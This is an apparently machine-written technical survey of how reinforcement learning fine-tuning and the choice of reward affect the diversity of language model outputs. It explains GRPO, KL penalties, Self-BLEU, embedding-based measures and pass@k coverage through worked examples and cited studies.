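# How the choice of reward in reinforcement learning fine-tuning affects the diversity of a language model's outputs

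## What does training on a reward change, and what could become narrower?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more probable. Developers use this stage to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant and, more recently, to make models better at mathematics and programming. As a side effect, the model's responses to a repeated prompt often resemble one another more than they did before this stage.

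In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a model trained on a reward for correct answers was asked one medical question thirty times and gave three different answers. Three is the right number if only three diagnoses fit the symptoms, but too few if a doctor would want to consider ten. The example also doesn't show what the same model would have answered before the training.

### A distribution over responses

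A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out:

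π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In reinforcement learning, π is called the policy. For each prompt, the model defines a distribution over an enormous number of possible responses, and a user sees only a few samples from it.

Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution without any training. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at t = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at t = 2. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature near 0 makes the sampler almost always pick the most probable token.

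Raising the temperature often works poorly as a remedy for samples that have become too alike. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. At most points in a text, nearly all tokens are unacceptable, but the softmax gives every one of them some probability, and a higher temperature increases their share. Suppose, for illustration, that at a temperature of 1, ten good tokens share 99% of the probability equally and 100,000 bad ones share the remaining 1% equally. The bad tokens' share rises to about 9% at a temperature of 1.2 and about 91% at a temperature of 2. In a simplified mathematical case, Verine and colleagues find that the model's coverage of the target distribution commonly rises with temperature at first, then falls below its starting level.

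An experiment on a model from OLMo, a family of open language models, had a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that the model's text was as varied as its training data, by an entropy measure, at a temperature of about 1.9, but that the text was worse on two separate measures of quality. Temperature also complicates comparisons between models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled every model at 0.6, although the developers of the pretrained one recommend 1.0, because using different temperatures would have caused part of the difference between models.

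### Learning from demonstrations and learning from a reward

After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses, called demonstrations, and train the model to predict each token of a response from the text before it. The loss is large wherever the data contain text to which the model assigns very low probability, so training pulls the model's outputs toward the spread of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are all alike, the model becomes narrow before any reward is used. Karouzos and colleagues followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training and found this in one version, which had learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by only two teacher models. At that stage it lost 62% of the pretrained model's diversity of meaning, averaged over fifteen tasks. Any claim that a reward narrowed a model should therefore state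 whether the comparison starts from the pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses instead of learning from demonstrations, and the reward scores each response, usually as a whole. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula that gives each response a weight. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from a fixed dataset and all have weight 1. In reinforcement learning, they come from the current policy, and their weights depend on the reward and can be negative. Because the responses come from the policy, reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy already produces at least occasionally. Because weights can be negative, it can also directly make responses less likely, which supervised fine-tuning never does.

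The quantity that the training tries to maximise is usually

E[reward] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start of the stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

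The KL divergence between the policy and the reference is zero when their distributions are identical. Suppose the reference gives four responses a probability of one quarter each, and after training the policy gives only the first. The divergence is then log 4, about 1.39. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, which makes the penalty in this example about 0.07 units of reward. Whether that is large depends on the scale of the reward. Some training runs, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, omit the penalty.

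*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for this training. For example, the policy writes four solutions to a mathematics problem, and a checker gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.5, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token receives its solution's advantage, so the update raises the probability of each token in the two correct solutions, including filler phrases, and lowers that of each token in the two wrong ones. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further once it has changed by more than a set fraction. The update also includes the KL penalty. The policy then writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

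The advantages depend only on the rewards in the group. If all four solutions had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the group would not have pushed the model in any direction. If only one had been correct, it would have received about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. The similarity between correct solutions does not affect their advantages. When two of the four are correct, each receives +1, whether they are word-for-word copies or one uses algebra and the other geometry.

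Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state that with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, the objective equals the total probability that the policy places on correct responses. A policy that always gives the same correct response therefore reaches the maximum, as does one that spreads its probability evenly over all correct responses. This means the reward does not discourage the policy from narrowing to a single correct response, though it does not prove that training must have that result.

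### Where the reward comes from

The reward in the procedure above can come from any source. In the older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model's score is a preference reward. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, trained their reward model on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. AI judges can also supply the comparisons.

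A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as whether the final answer to a problem matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. The reward is usually 1 or 0, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A graded reward allows values in between, such as the share of tests that a program passes. If four programs get rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 in GRPO, their advantages are roughly +1.5, +0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Training therefore also slightly raises the probability of the program that passed half its tests, whereas a strict check would have given it 0 and lowered its probability.

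When no program can check the response but a good reference answer is available, the reward can be the probability that the policy assigns to that answer after its own reasoning. A language model can also score the response directly, either on general quality or against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for the prompt.

These kinds of reward overlap. The reward in *DeepSeekMath* came from a learned model, as preference rewards do, but that model's training data was based on whether answers were correct. Rewards also differ in how often responses tie, which could affect diversity. A 0-or-1 check gives all correct responses the same reward, whereas a learned model gives almost every response a different score, so one response nearly always ranks highest.

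### Which diversity?

Researchers use "diversity" for several quantities, and a model can lose one while keeping another. Kirk and colleagues drew sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured per-input diversity by scoring the variety within each set of sixteen and averaging the scores. They measured across-input diversity by taking the first response to each prompt and scoring the variety among those responses. A model with one fixed but distinct response for every prompt would have no per-input diversity but high across-input diversity. If a model opened every reply with the same compliment and closed it with the same offer of help, a reader would notice the sameness across prompts, even if the middle varied widely from sample to sample.

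Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, and papers usually report its average over all the positions in a set of responses. It takes little compute to track during training, so it is often used as a warning sign of lost diversity. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under four settings, which pushed entropy up or down to different degrees. Entropy and the variety of word sequences in the responses moved together, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement). This correlation is strong, but it comes from one model and one set of competition problems.

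Token-level entropy doesn't always track the variety of a model's solutions. Suppose a model is split between "so" and "thus" at every step of a proof but always gives the same proof. Its entropy is considerable, but its samples contain only one idea. A second model might choose at random between algebra and geometry in its first token, then write a hundred-token solution with no further uncertainty. Its average entropy per token is below 0.01, even though its samples divide evenly between two methods. Lochab and colleagues warn of the first case, in which a model stays uncertain about individual tokens while its solutions narrow to a small set. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) therefore reports token-level entropy separately from answer-level entropy, which depends only on how evenly 32 responses are spread over different final answers.

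From here on, diversity without a qualifier means the variation among samples for one prompt, and narrowing means a fall in it. Different measures of this variation can give different results. Self-BLEU measures the overlap in wording between samples, while coverage is the chance that at least one of several samples is correct.

### When narrowing does harm, and when it does not

Much of the practical worry concerns repeated sampling. People often draw many responses from a model and keep the best, or take a majority vote among the answers, but this gains little if the responses are near-copies. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sixteen final answers from a fully trained Olmo 3 model amounted to about 1.3 distinct ones in meaning. That may not matter much for school arithmetic, but Kirk and colleagues name uses where variety is more clearly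 wanted, including story generation and red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

Narrowing can also hinder further training, because GRPO can only reinforce a method that appears in the group of sampled responses. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. A correct method that the policy uses once in a thousand responses will appear in about 6% of such groups. In the other 94%, it receives no reinforcement, and updates favouring more common solutions tend to lower its probability. Lochab and colleagues conclude that a method whose probability has fallen far below one over the group size cannot recover in practice.

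The effects may also reach users. Karouzos and colleagues cite experiments in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas, and others in which co-writing with a language model made the content of people's writing more similar. If millions of people consult a few models, they can all receive the same suggestion, even if it is a good one. But these experiments tested finished products, so we can't tell from them how much of the similarity is due to the reward.

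Training is meant to remove some diversity, because wrong answers add to it. The pretrained Olmo 3 gets about 56% of GSM8K problems right per attempt, and the fully trained model about 93%. The pretrained model's errors differ from one another and from the right answer, so they count as diversity, but losing them is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues try to separate out this kind of loss by measuring diversity among all samples and then among only the correct ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys checkable instructions about its form, 83% of the lost diversity was still missing among correct responses. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the share was only 38%, so most of the apparent narrowing came from the disappearance of wrong programs. Supervised fine-tuning also contributed to the loss on both benchmarks, so neither share can be attributed to the reward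 alone.

Under what conditions does training on a reward make a model's responses to the same prompt more alike than removing the bad ones alone would? How much of this depends on which reward the developers chose? What measurements could answer these questions?

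## How does Self-BLEU measure overlap between samples, and what does it miss?

Self-BLEU applies BLEU, a score designed for machine translation, to a model's own samples. Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to compare a machine's translation with translations by people. BLEU counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. The phrase "take a walk" contains three 1-grams (its words), two 2-grams ("take a" and "a walk") and one 3-gram.

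### From BLEU to Self-BLEU

For each length n, BLEU computes a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a human translation, called a reference. BLEU caps the credit for each n-gram at the largest number of times it appears in any single reference. Without this cap, the output "the the the the" would have perfect 1-gram precision against any reference containing "the". If no reference has "the" more than once, the cap limits the four copies to credit for one, so p₁ is 1/4.

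BLEU then combines the precisions up to a maximum length N, usually 4, into a geometric mean:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a two-word output could get a perfect score if it matched part of the reference. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 if c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r. With several references, r is the length of the one closest in length to the output.

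Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text generators, used BLEU to look for mode collapse. They took one generated sentence as the output and all the other generated sentences as its references, repeated this for every sentence, and averaged the scores. For k samples y₁ to y_k, this gives

Self-BLEU = (1/k) × Σᵢ BLEU(yᵢ, all the other samples)

A score of 1 means that every sample has a copy among the others, and a score near 0 means that the samples share almost no wording.

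Texygen's models generated image captions without a prompt, so Zhu and colleagues computed one score for a whole collection. Researchers who study fine-tuning usually compute Self-BLEU separately for each input. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with ten responses to each of 2,000 prompts per dataset. The models' scores on summaries of Reddit posts ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, measured diversity across summaries of 500 news articles, and none of the six models scored above 0.05. Summaries of different articles share little wording, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

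### A worked example

Suppose a model gives three responses to a request for something to do on Saturday:

- A: take a walk in the park
- B: take a run in the park
- C: bake the bread in the oven

Let N be 2. Response A has six words, and all but "walk" occur in B or C, so p₁ = 5/6. It has five 2-grams, and three of them ("take a", "in the" and "the park") occur in B or C, so p₂ = 3/5. All three responses have the same length, so there is no brevity penalty, and A scores √(5/6 × 3/5) ≈ 0.71. Response B scores the same.

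C shares only the words "in" and "the" with A and B. It contains "the" twice, but A and B contain it only once each, so only one copy counts and p₁ = 2/6. The only matching 2-gram is "in the", so p₂ = 1/5. C's score is √(2/6 × 1/5) ≈ 0.26. The Self-BLEU of the set is the average of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.26, about 0.56.

These three sentences can give very different scores under other settings:

| Setting | Self-BLEU |
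|---|---|
| n-grams up to 1, other samples as joint references | 0.67 |
| n-grams up to 2, joint references | 0.56 |
| n-grams up to 2, mean over pairs | 0.41 |
| n-grams up to 3, joint references | 0.33 |
| n-grams up to 4, joint references | 0 |
| n-grams up to 4, joint references, add-one smoothing | 0.41 |

### The choices behind a score

The zero in the table appears because no two responses share a run of four words (a 4-gram), and a geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero. A and B differ by only one word, yet the score is the same as for three unrelated sentences. The usual fix is smoothing, and the version in the table adds one to both the matches and the total for each run length above one word. Another common rule counts zero matches as 0.1 of a match, which would give a score of about 0.20. Long responses usually share at least one 4-gram, so smoothing matters mainly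 for short ones.

The maximum n-gram length affects the score and can also change which model looks more diverse. In Texygen, a language model trained in the ordinary way scored 0.92 with n-grams up to 2 and 0.41 with n-grams up to 5. Of the six models compared there, TextGAN was the third most diverse with a maximum of 2 and the least diverse with a maximum of 3. Sun and colleagues average the scores for 1- to 4-grams instead of choosing a single length.

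It matters more whether the other samples serve as references jointly or one at a time. With joint references, a response can get credit for matching one sample in its opening and another in its ending. Averaging over pairs compares the response with each sample separately, including those it barely resembles, which lowers the score. Papers don't always make clear which version they use. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) calls Self-BLEU "average pairwise BLEU" but gives the formula with joint references, and Shaib and colleagues describe it as a similarity between all pairs of texts.

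The joint version also depends heavily on the number of samples. Imagine a policy that picks with equal probability from ten responses, no two of which share a word. With two samples, the second matches the first one time in ten, so the expected Self-BLEU is 0.10. With ten samples, each has a 61% chance of matching at least one of the other nine (1 − 0.9⁹), so the expected score is 0.61. With sixteen samples it is 0.79. The policy is the same in each case, and the expected mean over pairs would stay at 0.10. Joint scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. Texygen's description leaves the number of sentences unclear, according to *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019), which uses 1,000, each scored against the other 999.

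Self-BLEU also depends on whether the software counts words or tokens. If a tokeniser splits "walking" and "walked" into "walk" plus an ending, the two overlap when counted as tokens but not as words.

Response length has a less predictable effect. A response that stops after "take a walk" copies half of A exactly, but the brevity penalty reduces its score against A to 0.37. Longer responses contain more common phrases, which can match by chance. Shaib and colleagues report that Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length, while scores based on the share of unique words correlated strongly with it. But their Self-BLEU scores were almost all close to zero, so there was little variation to correlate with length. Shaib and colleagues still advise reporting text length beside any diversity score. This advice also applies when comparing rewards, since training may change response length.

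When a model reasons before answering, evaluators must also choose whether to include the reasoning traces when computing Self-BLEU. Suppose two responses each contain a 900-word trace, with no wording in common, followed by the same 100-word answer. Their Self-BLEU is about 0.10 with the traces included and 1 without them. The score without traces reflects what a user sees when reading only the answers, while a researcher studying how the model searches for solutions would want to include the traces.

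Reasoning traces can also raise the score. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) sampled short stories from six models before fine-tuning them. Five had Self-BLEU scores between 9 and 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, but Qwen-3-8B scored 25. They attribute the higher score to Qwen's earlier post-training, because the model kept trying to reason step by step even without an instruction template.

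Some papers report Self-BLEU between 0 and 1, others multiply it by 100, and others reverse it so that a higher number means more diversity. For example, *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method for more varied reasoning, reports 1 − Self-BLEU. In paraphrasing research, "self-BLEU" can instead mean the overlap between a model's output and its input, which doesn't measure variety among samples.

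### Where wording and variety come apart

The responses "take a walk in the park", "stroll round your local gardens" and "go outside and wander among trees" have no words in common, so their unsmoothed Self-BLEU is 0, but they all give the same advice. Real samples show the same problem in milder forms. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) separates a response's intent, meaning its ideas, from its phrasing, and argues that a higher temperature mostly changes the phrasing. Raising the temperature could therefore lower Self-BLEU without producing many new ideas.

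The opposite error, a high score for samples that differ in substance, is likely in mathematics. Suppose two 100-word proofs open with the same 40-word restatement of the problem and close with the same 40-word statement of the result. The 20 words in the middle have nothing in common, because one proof uses algebra and the other geometry. With n-grams up to 4, each proof scores about 0.78 against the other. If reinforcement learning taught a model a standard layout for its solutions, Self-BLEU would rise even if the model still used as many methods as before.

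Random strings of words get an excellent (low) Self-BLEU because they rarely overlap. Klypa and Cherednichenko found a less extreme case when comparing loss functions for supervised fine-tuning. On short stories from a Mistral model, the ordinary loss gave a Self-BLEU of 22.5 out of 100 and a quality rating of 4.8 out of 5 from an AI judge. A loss that Verine and colleagues had proposed to increase diversity gave a Self-BLEU of 3.7, far below the 11.4 of the model before fine-tuning, but a quality rating of only 2.5. Klypa and Cherednichenko considered the output too poor to use and dropped this loss from most of their later tests. A low Self-BLEU therefore indicates useful diversity only if a separate measure shows that the samples are good, or if they are already known to be correct.

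### Other ways to score a set of samples

Distinct-n, a simpler measure than Self-BLEU, divides the number of different n-grams in the whole set by the total number of n-grams. The three Saturday suggestions contain 18 words, 10 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.56. Distinct-n doesn't separate repetition within a response from repetition between responses, so the pair "ha ha ha ha" and "no no no no" has a distinct-1 of only 0.25, although its Self-BLEU is 0.

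Distinct-n also tends to fall as responses get longer, because longer text repeats more words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this, though they still measure only wording. EAD divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from the same quantity of random draws. For C draws from a vocabulary of V items, the expected number is V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]. The correction can reverse which model scores as more diverse. Sun and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on instruction-following, once with ordinary RLHF and once with a reward that also penalised similarity between samples. The penalty lowered the distinct n-gram score slightly, from 0.169 to 0.160, but raised EAD from 0.65 to 0.68.

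To compare meaning, researchers often use an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Embedding distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity of two lists, averaged over all pairs of texts. It can be small for paraphrases that have no words in common. But two solutions to the same problem concern the same triangle or equation, so their embeddings may be close even when the methods differ. Chen and colleagues, whose training method relies on embeddings, concede that embeddings are an imperfect proxy for differences in reasoning.

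Self-BLEU and embedding similarity can move in opposite directions after the same training change. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to summarise posts, adding the similarity penalty to RLHF lowered Self-BLEU from 0.40 to 0.35 but raised average embedding similarity from 0.70 to 0.73. The summaries became more varied in wording but, by the embedding measure, closer in meaning. On instruction-following with Gemma-2B, the same penalty raised Self-BLEU from 0.31 to 0.35 and lowered embedding similarity from 0.77 to 0.75. Judged by either score alone, the method would seem to increase diversity on one task and reduce it on the other.

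Entailment-based measures test whether one response implies another. Semantic entropy, for example, groups responses that entail each other, then computes the entropy of the groups. If ten responses fall into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is about 1.03, equivalent to 2.8 equally common meanings. This works best for short answers. In a long response, one additional detail can break the entailment in one direction, so two versions of the same argument may end up in separate groups. *Intent Factored Generation* therefore uses a language model to judge whether two responses are similar enough for the task. These judgements aren't always consistent. The model may match the first response with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. The method then puts all three in one group, so small differences between matched responses can add up to a large difference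 within the group.

The Vendi score works with any measure of similarity, and the kind of variety it captures depends on that measure. Dividing every entry in the k × k table of similarities between k responses by k gives a matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), which can be read as an effective number of different responses. Four responses that form two pairs of copies, with no similarity between the pairs, have a score of exactly 2. Two responses with a similarity of 0.5 have a score of about 1.75. *Mind the Gap* (2025) computes the score from n-gram counts to measure variety of wording and from embeddings to measure variety of meaning.

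### Do these scores agree with people?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, designed a test to separate variety in wording from variety in content. They asked crowdworkers to write sets of responses whose content varied either a lot or a little, and to vary the wording in both cases. In one example, someone asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. The set with little variety in content has five versions of the same reply, including "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". The set with more variety includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?"

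Other people who rated the sets could tell the two kinds apart, but distinct-n scores did not separate them. Neural similarity models did better than n-gram scores but clearly worse than people. Tevet and Berant also generated sets with a language model at different temperatures. The n-gram scores tracked temperature well in those sets, and the researchers concluded that temperature mainly changes form. They didn't test Self-BLEU, but it also relies on n-grams, which suggests that it would have the same weakness. The test with human-written sets was deliberately difficult for n-gram scores, because the instructions removed most of the usual connection between wording and content. In ordinary samples from a model, responses with different ideas tend to use different words.

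*Echoes in AI* (2025), a study of repetition in story plots, compared several scores with human ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. The correlation was 0.33 for Self-BLEU, 0.23 for a distinct-n score and 0.50 for embedding similarity. It was 0.85 for a language model prompted to judge whether one plot entailed another, although the study itself proposed this method.

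By contrast, *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reports that human ratings correlated strongly with every automatic score tested, including BLEU overlap and embedding similarity. The disagreement could be partly due to the range of texts compared. If some sets contain near-copies and others contain unrelated stories, wording and content vary together, so almost any overlap score will rank the sets correctly. Sets that differ only in plot are harder to rank.

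Human ratings also have problems. In Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments, raters gave varied but badly written sets low marks for diversity, and they struggled with sets of more than ten responses. The first problem may also have affected *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), in which three people rated sets of five stories from models trained in different ways. They scored one method, DIVLM, 31% higher on diversity than another, DDPO, while the gap on the automatic score was 10.5%. The paper suggests that poor stories from DDPO may have lowered its diversity ratings. Raters who mark down clumsy writing will disagree with a score that rewards gibberish, but their ratings may reflect the quality of the writing rather than its diversity.

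More recent work often uses language models as judges. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), a language model's diversity ratings agreed with those of human experts 80.6% of the time. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures how unlikely each response is under a language model, given the earlier responses. On Tevet and Berant's data, this measure came close to matching an embedding baseline. It also revealed a flaw in part of the data, where some low-variety sets paraphrase a dramatic ending that is less likely under the model than the ordinary endings in the high-variety sets. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) observes that researchers widely use n-gram scores, embeddings and AI judges but have seldom examined whether the three agree.

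Most of this validation used stories, dialogue and short sentences, not long mathematical solutions or code. If Self-BLEU rises after training on a reward, with the same settings and similar response lengths, the samples have become more alike in wording. To tell whether they also express fewer ideas, one has to read them or use a measure of meaning, because lexical and semantic diversity don't always change together, as Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3.

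## What does best-of-n coverage measure, and is it a measure of diversity?

Coverage, which most papers call pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test set. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to evaluate Codex, a language model that writes programs. The paper checked each program with unit tests and argued against text-matching scores such as BLEU, because two programs can do the same job with little text in common.

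The formula for coverage has no term for how much a model's solutions differ, but researchers who train models with verifiable rewards now often treat coverage as a measure of diversity too. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), for example, describes pass@k as emphasising a model's ability to generate diverse solutions.

### The formula and its estimator

Suppose each response to a problem is correct with probability p. If the k responses are independent samples, they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the coverage on that problem is

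pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, coverage is 0.20 for one response, 0.67 for five and 0.97 for sixteen. Coverage on a test set, for a given number of responses, is the average coverage across its problems, each of which has its own p.

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate coverage from samples. The simplest way is to draw k responses and record whether any of them is correct. Each problem then contributes either 0 or 1, which makes the result noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of responses, count the c correct ones, and compute

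1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain only wrong ones. For example, suppose that 2 of 10 responses are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five responses, and 56 of them include no correct response, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, about 0.78.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues prove that the estimator with combinations is right on average. They also show that a simpler method, which estimates p as the fraction of correct responses and puts it into the first formula, is too low on average. Here that fraction is 2/10, and the simpler method gives 0.67. If the true p is 0.2, the true coverage at k = 5 is also 0.67, but the number of correct responses varies from one set of ten to another. Averaged over all possible sets, the estimator with combinations gives 0.67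 and the simpler method gives 0.59.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew n = 200 responses per problem to estimate coverage for k up to 100. According to *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024), evaluators typically set n equal to k to save compute, which makes the estimate noisy again. The n responses must also be separate attempts at the problem. *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (2026) criticises the practice of taking n as the number of test cases for a single program, since those test results all come from one attempt.

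### Choosing one response

Coverage equals the success rate of best-of-n only if a perfect selector picks a correct response whenever the n samples include one. For programs, good tests may provide such a selector. Otherwise the developer needs another way to choose, and the success rate can be far below coverage.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured this gap with Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of their 164 programming problems with one response per problem. With 100 responses, at least one was correct on 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the response with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5% of the problems, or about 57% of those with at least one correct response. Choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random.

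More samples don't necessarily help an imperfect selector, because they also include more wrong responses that it may pick. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 responses per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 responses to 98.44% with 10,000. When they selected answers by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

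Majority voting returns the most common final answer and needs no checker. Researchers score it in two ways, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025). The measure maj@k counts a problem as solved if more than half of the responses are correct, while cons@k requires only that the correct answer be the most common. In weighted voting, each response counts in proportion to its score from a reward model. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of both ordinary and weighted voting approaches a limit as the number of samples grows.

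The variety of wrong answers can change the result of a vote. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.3. If a single wrong answer has the other 0.7, a vote among many samples will almost always choose it. If seven wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each, the correct answer will almost always win. Coverage with sixteen samples is 0.997 in both cases.

Max@k, the expected highest reward among k responses, is the counterpart of pass@k for graded rewards, and the two are identical when every reward is 0 or 1. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) uses max@k for programs whose reward is the share of tests passed, and also trains a model to increase it. Suppose four programs have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and k is 2. Of the six possible pairs, three have a maximum of 1, two have a maximum of 0.5 and one has a maximum of 0, so the estimate of max@2 is 4/6,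 about 0.67. If only a full pass counts, pass@2 is 3/6, or 0.50.

### Variety among correct answers does not count

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 20% of its responses and by geometry in another 20%. After training, it uses algebra in 40% of its responses and never uses geometry. The probability p that a response is correct is still 0.4, so coverage is unchanged at every k. At k = 4, for example, it is 0.87 both before and after training. Coverage would also stay the same if all the correct responses became word-for-word copies of each other.

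d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found an extreme case of high coverage with little variety. They built ModeBench, a collection of tasks with several valid solutions, on which a program checks each response and identifies which solution it gives. In one task, the model has to colour a graph under a set of rules. They drew eight responses to each of 128 such problems from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and all 1,024 were correct. Yet eight responses contained only 1.16 different colourings on average, and 95.1% of the pairs of correct responses gave the same one.

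Counting the different correct answers doesn't fully separate variety from accuracy. For example, suppose a problem has two correct answers. Model X is right 20% of the time and gives each answer equally often, while model Y is right 90% of the time but gives one of them in 90% of its correct responses. In eight responses, X produces 1.14 different correct answers on average and Y produces 1.53. Y produces more because it is right more often, even though its correct responses are less varied.

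d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore use the probability that two correct responses give different solutions:

1 − Σ q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that give solution c. X scores 0.50 and Y scores 0.18. On the first three difficulty levels of ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues report that frontier models were right 99.1% of the time but averaged 0.232 on this measure. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters scored 0.570, but 27.3% of its answers were correct. The measure requires a checker that can tell solutions apart, which is feasible for graph colourings but much harder for free-form proofs. It is also undefined when no response is correct.

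Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, compared the effects of two training methods on coverage and variety. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on school mathematics problems. One method was GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. The other sampled eight solutions per problem and used the shortest correct one as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. They ran each method three times and evaluated the results on 100 problems from GSM8K:

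| Measure after training | GRPO | Shortest correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
| pass@8 | 0.914 | 0.910 |
| pass@32 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Distinct 3-grams among correct solutions | 0.436 | 0.512 |

Token entropy and the number of different final answers fell in every GRPO run and rose in every run of the other method. The difference in final answers is weak evidence, because a GSM8K problem has only one correct answer, and Rath and colleagues found that most of the difference was due to accuracy. The difference in wording among correct solutions is more informative. It was still 14% after they cut all solutions to the same maximum length, though they could compute it for only two runs per method.

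The two methods had almost the same coverage at k = 8 and k = 32, but this doesn't cleanly demonstrate the formula, because they differed in single-sample accuracy. Since coverage was also close to its maximum of 1, Rath and colleagues repeated the comparison on difficult problems from MATH-500, where pass@16 stayed below 0.67, and again found no detectable difference from k = 4 onward. But with so few problems, they could have missed a real difference. On GSM8K, they estimate that they could have missed differences of up to 0.02 or 0.03 at k = 8 and k = 32.

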